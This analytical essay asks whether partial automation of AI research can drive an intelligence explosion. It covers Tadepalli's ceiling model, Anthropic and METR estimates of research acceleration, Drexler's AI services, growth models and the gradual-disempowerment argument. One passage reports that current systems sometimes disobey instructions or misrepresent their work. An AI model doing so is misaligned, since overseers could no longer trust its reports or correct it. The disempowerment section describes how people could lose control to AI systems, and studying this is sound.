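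Human review has already limited partial automation on a small scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's Claude came to write so much code that people could not review it fast enough. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If writing code takes 80% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20%, even a machine that wrote the code instantly would make the project only five times faster, because the reviewers would still need as long as before.

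### A ceiling on research

Amdahl's law allows no trade-off between writing and reviewing. Tadepalli published a model in October 2026 that allows some. It divides AI research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity (the amount of research the laboratory can do in a given time) cannot exceed

L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

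- **L** is the number of human researchers.
- **a** is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- **s** is how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. At 0 it doesn't help at all, and the model covers values from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

Suppose research consists of ten equally large tasks, AI can do nine of them, and s is 0. All the people can move to the tenth task and do ten times as much of it as when they covered all ten. Research capacity therefore rises to ten times the human level and stops there, as Amdahl's law predicts.

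If s is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the ceiling is about 366 times the human level. The ceiling is so much higher because, for example, a laboratory short of new ideas can partly compensate by testing its existing ideas more thoroughly.

Getting close to that ceiling takes an enormous amount of AI labour. Research capacity also cannot exceed the human and AI labour added together, so AI labour equal to the human staff can at most double it. Tadepalli's formula gives these capacities when AI can do 90% of the tasks:

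| AI labour, compared with the human staff | Research capacity at s = 0 | Research capacity at s = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 times the human level | 2 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 68 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 207 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 366 times |

A leading company might have enough chips to reach the lower rows. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. A company with 5,000 people and 5 million AI researchers would have 1,000 AI researchers per person, which would put it in the row for 1,000 times. Even at s = 0.61, it would then gain more from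 a given percentage increase in people than from the same percentage increase in AI labour.

The difference between 10 and 366 comes entirely from s, and nobody has measured s for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI, and such models rely on estimates of how well machines substitute for workers across the whole economy.

Both ceilings may also be too high, because the calculation assumes that people can move freely to the tasks that AI cannot do. If the remaining task were choosing research directions, for example, a thousand former programmers would probably not do it a thousand times faster than one experienced scientist.

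### Why the automated share must keep growing

If AI can only ever do a fixed set of research tasks, the remaining tasks limit how fast research can go, however good AI becomes at the ones it can do. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality takes more research than the last. With the speed of research capped, progress must eventually slow down. An AI that did 90% of AI research perfectly and never learned the rest could speed up progress greatly for a while, but it could not sustain an intelligence explosion.

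It might seem to follow that an explosion has to wait until AI can do everything. In Tadepalli's model it does not, although AI never takes over the last of the tasks. What matters is that the share left to people keeps shrinking:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at s = 0 | Ceiling at s = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times the human level | 366 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |
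| 99.9% | 1,000 times | About 49 million times |

The share of tasks AI can do never reaches 100%, but the ceiling rises without limit.

A high ceiling is useless without the labour to reach it. If AI could do 99.9% of the tasks but supplied no more labour than the human staff, capacity would still only double, because the same AI labour would be spread over more tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, the labour can grow only if each chip does more research. Tadepalli therefore arrives at two conditions for a software intelligence explosion:

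- **Capability:** each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double the ceiling. For this, the share of tasks that only people can do must keep shrinking fast enough.
- **Efficiency:** each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double the AI research that the same chips can do.

He measures each condition by a return, the number of doublings gained for each doubling of research. A return above 1 meets the condition, because each round of improvement then produces more than enough research for the next. The long-run outcome depends on the lower return, so very rapid automation cannot compensate for slow gains in efficiency, or vice versa.

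In the model, software quality becomes infinite at a finite date when both returns are above 1, though a minimum generation time would remove the infinity here too.

The narrow route to a singularity therefore requires a machine that keeps acquiring the research skills it lacks, rather than one with a fixed set. But these only need to be skills of AI research, so the model does not require the machine to learn to write novels or treat patients.

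### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by comparing how fast AI software became more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it grew. He estimates that efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Because efficiency grew slightly faster, the return is 1.07.

The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has published a list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates from the times people needed for METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60%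 of the work left to people. If people did half of the research, one doubling would reduce their share to about 20%, and another to about 8%. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% of simulations | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
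| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The central estimate of 3.45 is rather favourable, since the median capability return in the simulations was 2.01.

The 49% is the share of Tadepalli's simulations that met both conditions, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He drew the inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The evidence also comes from years when computing power and research staff were growing, whereas the question is what would happen if both stayed fixed.

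The result depends heavily on such choices, as the efficiency figure shows. It combines four published estimates, one from the falling price of running AI models and three from the computing power needed to train them. Used alone, they would give returns of about 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the price estimate, since his model needs running costs, and a sixth to each of the others. With equal weights, the central return would be 0.92, which fails the condition.

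The lowest estimate is hard to dismiss. It counts only improvements that help equally at any scale and excludes those that help mainly when developers use more computing power. The excluded improvements made up most of the gains between 2012 and 2023. Chan and colleagues therefore expect returns to be lower than the historical record suggests if computing power stops growing. But the estimate is about training, so it may have little bearing on the cost of running AI researchers.

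The capability figure of 60% is based on only 15 METR tasks, those with measured human times of more than four hours. If Tadepalli had included all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would have automated only about 30% of the remaining work. The central return would then be about 1.4, which is still above 1.

The length of a task may also be the wrong guide to how hard AI will find it. An experienced researcher might need only ten minutes to decide which of two experiments should get the company's chips, and a model that could work alone for a week might still choose badly. If people are left with short decisions like this, a longer time horizon for AI will not necessarily reduce their share of the work.

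Tadepalli is more confident that the efficiency condition is the more likely one to fail, since the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at the same level of performance would therefore do more to settle the question than better data on any of his other inputs.

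### Chips for training and experiments

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run AI researchers. A real company also needs them to train new models and run experiments, and he says a shortage of chips for experiments could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

The evidence on this is contradictory. Tadepalli cites a study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who estimated how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. When they counted all the computing power used for research, they found that the two were good substitutes. When they counted only experiments on the scale of the largest models, they found no sign that labour could replace computing power.

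Which result applies depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that researchers can already use very small models to predict some results, and that more research might improve those predictions. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a company might not find out until it has paid to train the large model.

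Training also takes time, often three months or more for the largest models. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving a finished model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

The model may understate how likely an explosion is. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on one task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which features prominently in some other forecasts.

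### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies publish most of the evidence on whether partial automation of AI research can sustain itself. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company arrived at the figure.

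Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 categories. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated AI involvement in it on a scale from none to full autonomy. On this scale, Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but more than 90% of it involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

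Neither 26% nor 90% is the automated share in Tadepalli's formula, because a person who still does half of a task has not handed it over, and supervising the work Claude leads also takes time. If AI could do only the work it leads (26%), the ceiling would be about 1.35 times the human level at s = 0 and 2.2 times at s = 0.61. If it could do everything in which it collaborates (90%), the ceilings would be 10 and 366 times the human level. Outsiders cannot work out a better figure because Anthropic published only totals, not the ratings for each task.

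The index also relies on Claude's judgement of its own work. That could bias the level in either direction, though a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from rating error alone.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing a training run, from research, and its evidence is much stronger for engineering. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear. The extra code may lead to more working experiments, or it may only add to the code that people have to review.

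OpenAI has made a similar claim. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. The comparison seems apt, because Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki, note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions or misrepresent their work, so people still have to intervene.

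Independent tests are rarer and generally less favorable. Chan and colleagues warn that success on benchmarks does not always make real work more productive. They cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. SWE-bench tests AI on real software problems, and the title means that projects would reject many of the code changes that pass it.

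Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists another test, from November 2026, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build large models, so its work is only partly like that of a laboratory such as Anthropic.

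AI has done better on research tasks with a clear measure of success. Chan and colleagues cite a system that solved a problem in AI safety research better than human experts did. Another system generated its own research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. The work left for people seems to be mostly judging which questions matter and whether a result can be trusted.

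### Whether progress has become faster

A company can automate much of its work without making progress much faster, so measuring how much it has automated is not enough to show how much its research has sped up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

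Anthropic's earlier figures warranted caution. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. METR identified problems with the sample size and question framing of the staff survey behind part of the argument, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

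The best evidence so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change.

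Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

METR's result may not contradict Anthropic's August report, because the two use different baselines. METR compared the present pace with the pace before October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. Anthropic compared it with the pace of research without AI.

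The figure of 1.9 is also less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The result also depends on the choice of scale, as chess ratings do.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would especially help readers judge whether the tasks left to people will slow the rest of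 the research.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

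### Faster workers and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmark scores show. Those who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the whole company were 12 times as productive, one might expect progress to be far more than 1.9 times as fast.

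Part of the gap may be exaggeration, since the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The best internal model was also available for only part of the year over which METR measured progress. But the bottleneck objection also predicts a gap. Programmers who finish their code 12 times faster still have to wait for a training run to end, and somebody has to decide what the next one should test.

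Researchers disagree about how much staff must speed up to double the pace of progress. Anthropic claimed it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold speed-up. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about eightfold. The same speed-up reported by staff can therefore suggest either that progress has already doubled or that it is nowhere near doubling.

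### One speed-up or many

Even a reliable figure of 1.9 would not show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose AI took over coding in 2026 and no other tasks afterwards. Progress would speed up once, because the same people could get more done, and the first year would look much like the beginning of an explosion. Progress would then stop accelerating because the remaining tasks would hold it back.

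Something similar may have happened before. Epoch AI tested several curves against the history of AI capabilities and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The best fit was two straight lines, so progress seems to have switched to a faster but steady rate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, apparently caused the switch. A new training method can produce a change like this without any feedback from AI research.

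Anthropic's recent record is harder to interpret. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at its public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise a steady rate of progress. The unreleased models make continued acceleration more plausible, but they cover only a few months and outsiders cannot test them.

Anthropic's inputs, including computing power, were also growing during the period, though METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the explanation. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, under which acceleration sustains itself only if AI progress speeds up even when human labour and computing power stop growing. Chan and colleagues cite this analysis for the judgement that the productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary level, though gains from newer systems are probably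 approaching it.

That judgement came before METR's November report, which makes the gains look larger than most outside evidence had suggested. The report does not settle the efficiency condition, because faster-rising benchmark scores do not show how much more research the same chips can do. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report data that would help settle it, including how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. With several years of this data, outsiders could see whether the pace kept rising faster than growth in chips and staff could explain.

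## Whether narrow systems could bring about what Vinge and Kurzweil forecast

A speed-up in AI research could stay inside a few companies. Vinge and Kurzweil forecast changes to human life as a whole, and their forecasts combine three outcomes that could arrive separately:

- **Much faster technology and economic growth.** This needs a great deal of useful work, which many separate machines could do.
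- **Events that people can no longer predict or steer.** This needs machines that act faster than people or take over their roles, whether or not any one machine is brilliant.
- **Human minds enlarged by machines.** This needs machines that can do part of a person's thinking, and a good connection to the person.

No item on this list mentions a superhuman mind, and economic growth has sped up greatly before without one. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth rates rose substantially over the past million years, roughly in proportion to population. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas. Much of the rise came in the last ten thousand years, when human brains hardly changed. A very large number of machines with ordinary abilities might speed up growth in the same way.

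### Drexler's comprehensive services

The most developed case for narrow systems comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Together, the services eventually cover every task, including developing new services.

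Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and no such service exists. One system interprets the request and prompts the hospital to define "miss". Others suggest designs, then build and test the service. Once the hospital uses it, further systems monitor it and collect complaints for the next version. The hospital gains a new ability, although no single system did the whole job.

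Drexler can rely on narrow parts and still claim general results because he treats the process of developing new services as what makes the whole system general. In the slides for a workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". A city is general in a similar way. No resident can do every job, but its schools can train someone for a job that did not exist ten years ago.

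Services can take over AI research, so they can speed up their own improvement. Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, and infers that this will include the parts of AI research that people still do. The conclusion follows, but a sceptic would reject the premise, which already assumes that no task resists automation for good. Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

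His services perform narrow tasks but may have very broad knowledge. A translation system would work better if it understood psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, yet it would use this knowledge only to translate. Its capability is narrow only because of how its developers trained and deployed it. If they wanted an adviser on chemistry, they would already have much of what they needed.

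AI developers now mostly train one large language model on text about a wide range of subjects, then adapt it to particular jobs with further training, instructions and tools. The same model can write code for one customer and summarise contracts for another. Customers still buy bounded services, as Drexler expected, but a single broad system often provides many of them.

### Would integrated agents win?

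A common objection to Drexler is that a single agent with broad abilities would outcompete a collection of services. A company could have one agent run its whole supply chain, whereas if it used twenty services it would have to pass information between them. Each hand-off takes time and may lose a detail that matters later. Some customers also have goals too open-ended to divide among services in advance. For example, someone who just wants more money would prefer an agent that could find its own way to earn it.

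In his earlier book, *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge made a related objection to this in 1993. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

By 2019 Drexler had a better answer than rules, arguing that bounded services are more competitive products anyway. A translation service is cheaper to run without the equipment for developing AI, which it doesn't need. A developer can test a stable product thoroughly before selling it, which is harder with an agent that keeps rewriting itself. Keeping development separate from the service also lets a company pool experience. Every self-driving car can learn from the millions of miles the whole fleet drives in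 a day without having to redesign itself.

Evidence from the market so far partly supports each side. AI companies have put great effort into building agents that work for hours without help, which suggests that customers dislike dividing up their own work. But most of these agents still do a specified task and then stop, and Drexler counts such agents as services.

Whether narrow systems could bring about the singularity depends more on which kind of system comes first than on which eventually prevails. Drexler expects the world to have superhuman abilities of every kind, spread across AI services, by the time anyone can build a self-transforming general agent. If he is right, rapid progress could begin before such an agent exists. If integrated agents prevail early, the superhuman general intelligence that Good described might drive the change instead.

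Drexler's collection may also count as a superhuman general intelligence itself. In Vinge's network route, a large computer network and its users could together become superhumanly intelligent. He also thought that a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler parts. So, on Vinge's view, a superhuman intelligence could be made of narrow systems. But he writes of networks that "wake up", which Drexler's account doesn't require. Drexler's services serve the many purposes of their users and have no common purpose of their own.

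I think Drexler's services, taken together, meet the standard of ability, but whether they form a *mind* remains open. Drexler has shown that general intelligence need not be in one machine. But because his services would together be able to learn any task, he has not shown that a singularity could happen without general intelligence.

### From AI research to other fields

Drexler's services become comprehensive only if progress in AI research leads to progress in other fields. Some of that progress would spread almost automatically. If researchers halve the cost of running a model, a lawyer and a biologist who use it both pay less. Better training methods also tend to improve many abilities at once.

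Even with unlimited effective compute, other abilities may lag behind if no program can score the answers. Ord adds that they may also lag because the available training data lacks a lot of information about many fields, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. An experienced nurse, for example, may notice that a patient looks wrong before any measurement changes. More compute doesn't supply knowledge that nobody has recorded. Ord also points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn how the world works.

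Slow experiments delay each discovery, but they need not limit how many discoveries arrive each year. Suppose that finding a drug takes three years and testing it in patients takes seven. A machine that found drugs instantly would cut the wait for any one drug only from ten years to seven. But it might also find ten times as many drugs, and hospitals could test them at the same time. After seven years, new treatments would arrive ten times as often, provided there were enough patients, doctors and money for the trials.

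*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI, like earlier technologies, will spread only as fast as people and institutions can change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they just put them in place of steam engines. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned factories around the motors and retrained their staff. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system must likewise settle who is responsible for its errors and what the doctors should now do.

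This objection is strongest for hospitals, courts and power stations, where a mistake can kill or ruin someone. It is weaker for AI companies, which can change their working methods in weeks. AI research could therefore advance quickly while most of the economy adopted the results slowly.

### More code than software

Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to transform, because its product is digital, its workers adopt new tools early, and a program can check much of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They followed three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that take an assignment and work alone.

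They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison with people who had not adopted the tool at the time could have misled them, because many of those people were using other AI tools privately. The effects of all three generations together shrink at almost every step from writing code to publishing a program:

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
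|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The much-quoted 180% rise in coding activity is a rise in commits, while releases rose by 30%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% therefore comes from the two older kinds of tool.

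Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. People still have to review changes, test the product and decide when it is ready. The elasticity is s in Tadepalli's model, where a value of 0.25 would lower the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated from 366 times the human level to about 22 times. This comparison is rough because the two models divide up the work differently.

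The effect was smaller still when the software reached its users. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether those apps are poor or whether people need longer to find them. They cite a similar finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

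Usage is an imperfect measure of value because people have limited time for apps. If every app became twice as useful, total use might hardly change. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have done more good. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the estimates are less reliable than those of a randomised trial, though the researchers ran several checks for this.

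Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that great skill at one task quickly transforms everything around it. Developers produced 17 times as much code but only 30% more releases. A defender of the narrow view can answer that the remaining steps to a release are also tasks, which later systems may learn. That is probably right, but those systems would then succeed by becoming less narrow.

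### Growth with tasks that resist automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that when farms became far more productive, food became cheap and agriculture shrank as a share of the economy. People spent more of their money on services that had improved slowly. Growth then depended increasingly on those services, since further gains in farming affected only a small part of total spending. They write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

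In their model, the economy needs many kinds of task, and machines can do only some of them. If that share stays fixed, output has a ceiling like the one on research in Tadepalli's model, which borrows from theirs. If people keep automating a constant fraction of the tasks that remain, output can grow steadily for ever. Each year it eventually grows by a factor of

(1 − q)^(−1/(1 − s))

Here q is the fraction of the remaining tasks that people automate each year, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which must be below 1. The table covers the case in which s is 0.5 and investors build enough machines to do the newly automated work.

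| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth per year | Time until machines do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 229 years |
| 5% | 11% | 45 years |
| 10% | 23% | 22 years |

Growth in the model depends on the pace of automation, so a high share of automated tasks is not enough to speed up growth. In the top row, machines do nearly all the work after a few centuries, and the economy still grows at 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which workers keep earning about two thirds of all income even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. They become very well paid because their tasks remain essential.

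The top row also resembles history. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that the US economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, while machines took over one kind of work after another. He also notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen by nearly as much. Jones thinks automating intelligence could accelerate growth, but he expects the weak links to slow it.

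All of this depends on s being below 1. If machine work could fully make up for scarce human work, the ceiling would disappear. Aghion and colleagues also treat the pace of automation as given. A loop in which AI speeds up automation could move an economy from the top row of the table to the bottom row, and then beyond it.

### When the gains pay for more chips

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model feedback loops in which progress in one field of research helps others, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

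The growth equation for AI research shows how a modest second loop can tip the balance. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if r, the return to research effort, is above 1. Epoch AI's best estimate, from a chess engine, was 0.83. Now suppose that each doubling of software efficiency earns enough money to increase the stock of chips by m doublings. The condition becomes

r × (1 + m) > 1

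With r at 0.83, m has to be only slightly above 0.2, which means about 15% more chips for each doubling of efficiency. Tadepalli left out this loop through money because he doubts that chip supply can respond within the short period that most concerns people. New factories take years to build, so this loop is slower than the one through software.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a finite-time singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result if task automation advances fast enough.

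This gives the narrow view some support, because AI has to master only one industry and a small part of the others. But AI must also go on automating further tasks, as in Tadepalli's model, so a system that starts narrow has to become broader. Somebody also has to pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the economic loop can run through the revenue of a single AI company as well as through a whole economy. But an AI whose only skill was improving AI would have few buyers outside the industry, so the company would depend on investors who expected broader abilities later.

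Research skill may not matter most for growth. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone, since people would still have to dig the mines and assemble the robots. By this reasoning, an AI that could do ordinary physical work might transform the economy sooner than one that could prove any theorem.

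### Losing influence without a superhuman mind

Very simple systems can already produce events that nobody can follow as they happen. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive the US stock market down by about 9% before it recovered most of the loss, and much of this happened within minutes. Regulators needed nearly five months to publish an explanation. Each program did only one narrow job, but together they acted too fast for people to intervene. An automatic rule, installed in advance, helped stop the fall by pausing trading in one important market for five seconds. The crash was therefore unpredictable in a milder sense than Vinge's, because people could understand it afterwards and had prepared for something like it.

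Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower and more lasting loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use the substitute, even if they would rather keep people.
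4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can press for laws that favour it.

Gradual disempowerment does not require any machine to plan it or want power. AI systems that did each job only as well as an average worker, but for a tenth of the cost, might be enough if together they covered most of the work that gives people influence. This route therefore needs great breadth but only moderate ability, whereas a loop confined to AI research needs very high ability in one industry.

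Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil relies less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, and it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government loses one reason to serve its people, though Norway still needs Norwegians to work, vote and defend the country.

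The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people could use AI to protect themselves. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, they can warn people who are losing influence and help them agree on a response, such as a tax on AI income or a law that reserves certain decisions for people. People would also still own the companies and hold the votes, at least at first. Drexler is optimistic for another reason. He expects generals and executives to hand tactical decisions to AI, where speed is an advantage, but sees little pressure to hand over strategic ones, because people have time to weigh the AI's advice.

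But obedient AI does not solve the problem of competition. Each company may gain by replacing its staff, even if every owner would prefer that none did. People can also lose control without handing over any strategic decisions. For example, a minister may still formally approve the budget when AI has collected the figures, drafted the budget and explained the alternatives. The reply shows that people could prevent disempowerment if they acted together, but they would have to do so while institutions still depended on them, because they would have less bargaining power later.

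Ord warns that faster AI research could outrun society's ability to understand and respond, and that it would widen the gap between the leading company and its rivals. If research ran at ten times its present pace, a rival three months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. AI systems that were good only at AI research could therefore weaken people's ability to steer events before changing much else.

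### Enlarging minds with narrow tools

Narrow systems have enlarged human thinking since long before AI, if a calculator or a map counts. A closer connection between people and computers could take this further. Vinge suggested a link through the optic nerve, which might carry about a million bits per second. It would need an enormous web of electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. He thought adding the link while keeping normal sight would be vastly harder, and he proposed experiments in which animal embryos developed with the electrodes in place. Specialised tools for surgery and brain imaging might solve much of this problem without general AI.

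What a person gains by merging with machines depends on what those machines can do. Kurzweil's merger needs them to do most of what a neocortex does, but Drexler's services could together cover that range, working toward goals the person provides. This fits Vinge's easier road to superhuman intelligence, and it requires no machine that is superhuman in general.

The limit may then be the person's own attention. If someone directed 10,000 AI researchers, and each wrote a ten-page report every day, that person could read only 24 of the reports in eight hours at two minutes a page, or about a quarter of one per cent. Other services could summarise the rest, but they would also be choosing what the person sees. A faster link would help only if the brain could take in more through it. At some point, it becomes unclear whether the machines are extending the person's mind or only working for the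 person.

### What Vinge would call the singularity

Vinge would not count faster growth alone as the singularity, and dismissed it as a glut of technical riches. Thousands of new apps without users are a small example of such a glut. He expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, leading to "true technological unemployment", but he listed this as a symptom of the approaching singularity.

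Gradual disempowerment would look more like Vinge's forecast to the people living through it, because he also expected change "beyond any hope of control". But he attributed that loss of control to minds greater than human. If people lost their influence to millions of cheap and fairly ordinary machines, his definition would not apply, even if the human era ended as he had feared. Kurzweil's 2005 definition could cover this case more easily, because it depends on how fast and how deeply technology transforms human life.

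Drexler's services are the hardest case for Vinge, who predicted that progress would eventually stop if nothing ever woke up. If a collection of bounded services kept progress accelerating for decades, he would have to call the collection a superhuman intelligence or give up that prediction. His remarks about networks and societies of mind suggest that he would have called it superhuman. He even imagined that, with computers embedded everywhere, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".
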